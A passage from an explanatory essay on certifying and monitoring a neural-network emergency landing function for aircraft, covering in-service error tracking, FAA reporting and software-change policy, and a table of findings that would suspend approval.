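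A system that performs well on average can also perform poorly in emergencies. Stopping to wait for remote help is a reasonable fallback for one car, but during the San Francisco power cut, many Waymo cars stopped together and blocked roads. A safety case for a fleet should therefore include events that affect every vehicle at once.

### Monitoring the function in service

Once the landing function is in service, the manufacturer can test claims that previously rested on estimates. The neural network can run during every normal landing without controlling anything, and software can then compare its estimate of the runway's position with where the pilot landed. If the 2,500 aircraft make 750,000 landings a year, one dangerous error per 10,000 landings would give the manufacturer about 75 errors a year to study. The manufacturer should also record every prompt, takeover and cancellation, and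 every time the monitor disconnects the network.

The fleet will provide much less evidence of lives saved. If the system is needed 10⁻⁷ times per flight hour, a fleet flying 750,000 hours a year will need it about once every 13 years. Wrong activations will probably occur first. At the claimed rate, the fleet would average 0.75 wrong activations a year, and the chance of three or more in one year would be about 4%. Three in one year would be good reason to doubt the claim, even if every pilot recovered.

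The FAA's policy on non-required equipment gives a useful minimum for reporting, although the landing function would need approval under the ordinary rules. Approval holders must report failures, malfunctions and defects, tell the FAA about safety-critical problems in service, and work quickly on corrections. The policy also recommends a database of units delivered and feedback from users. The number delivered matters because three wrong activations among 100 aircraft is a much higher rate than three among 10,000.

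Under the same policy, the FAA approves a particular software version as part of the equipment. A change that requires a new evaluation may also need a new part number, so that mechanics can tell the versions apart. Even slight retraining of a learned component should count as a change that needs evaluation. Retraining might raise a network's overall success rate from 99% to 99.5% but cause it to start failing on runways with faded markings. The applicant should repeat the earlier tests, report results for each condition separately and add test airports that are new to the developers. If the developers keep adjusting the network until it passes the same test, the test no longer measures how the network will perform elsewhere.

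Changes outside the network can invalidate the safety case too. A shorter interval between prompts would cause more wrong activations, and a new supplier of runway data could introduce an error that affects both the network and the monitor. New operators may fly in conditions that the training data didn't include.

Before a system is approved, its manufacturer and the authority should agree on which findings will suspend the approval. If they wait until a problem appears, the manufacturer will have a financial reason to explain it away.

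| Finding | Part of the safety case it defeats | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One fault can mislead both the network and the monitor | Independence | Withdraw approval for camera-guided landings until the manufacturer separates them |
| A healthy pilot tries to cancel and cannot | Release of control | Disable the whole function immediately |
| Three wrong activations in a year in the example fleet | The claimed activation rate | Disable automatic activation and investigate |
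| The network reports a clear runway when an aircraft is on it | Obstacle detection | Stop relying on the camera to clear a runway, and review every recorded landing for similar errors |
| The manufacturer concealed failures or changed the software without approval | Trust in all the evidence | Withdraw approval until independent assessors have checked the evidence again |

An authority need not wait for a crash to act on any of these. But withdrawing the whole function also removes its protection, so the designer should make it possible to disable each part separately. If healthy pilots keep missing the prompts, the manufacturer can switch off automatic activation and leave the button working, so that a passenger can still press it to land the aircraft if the pilot collapses.
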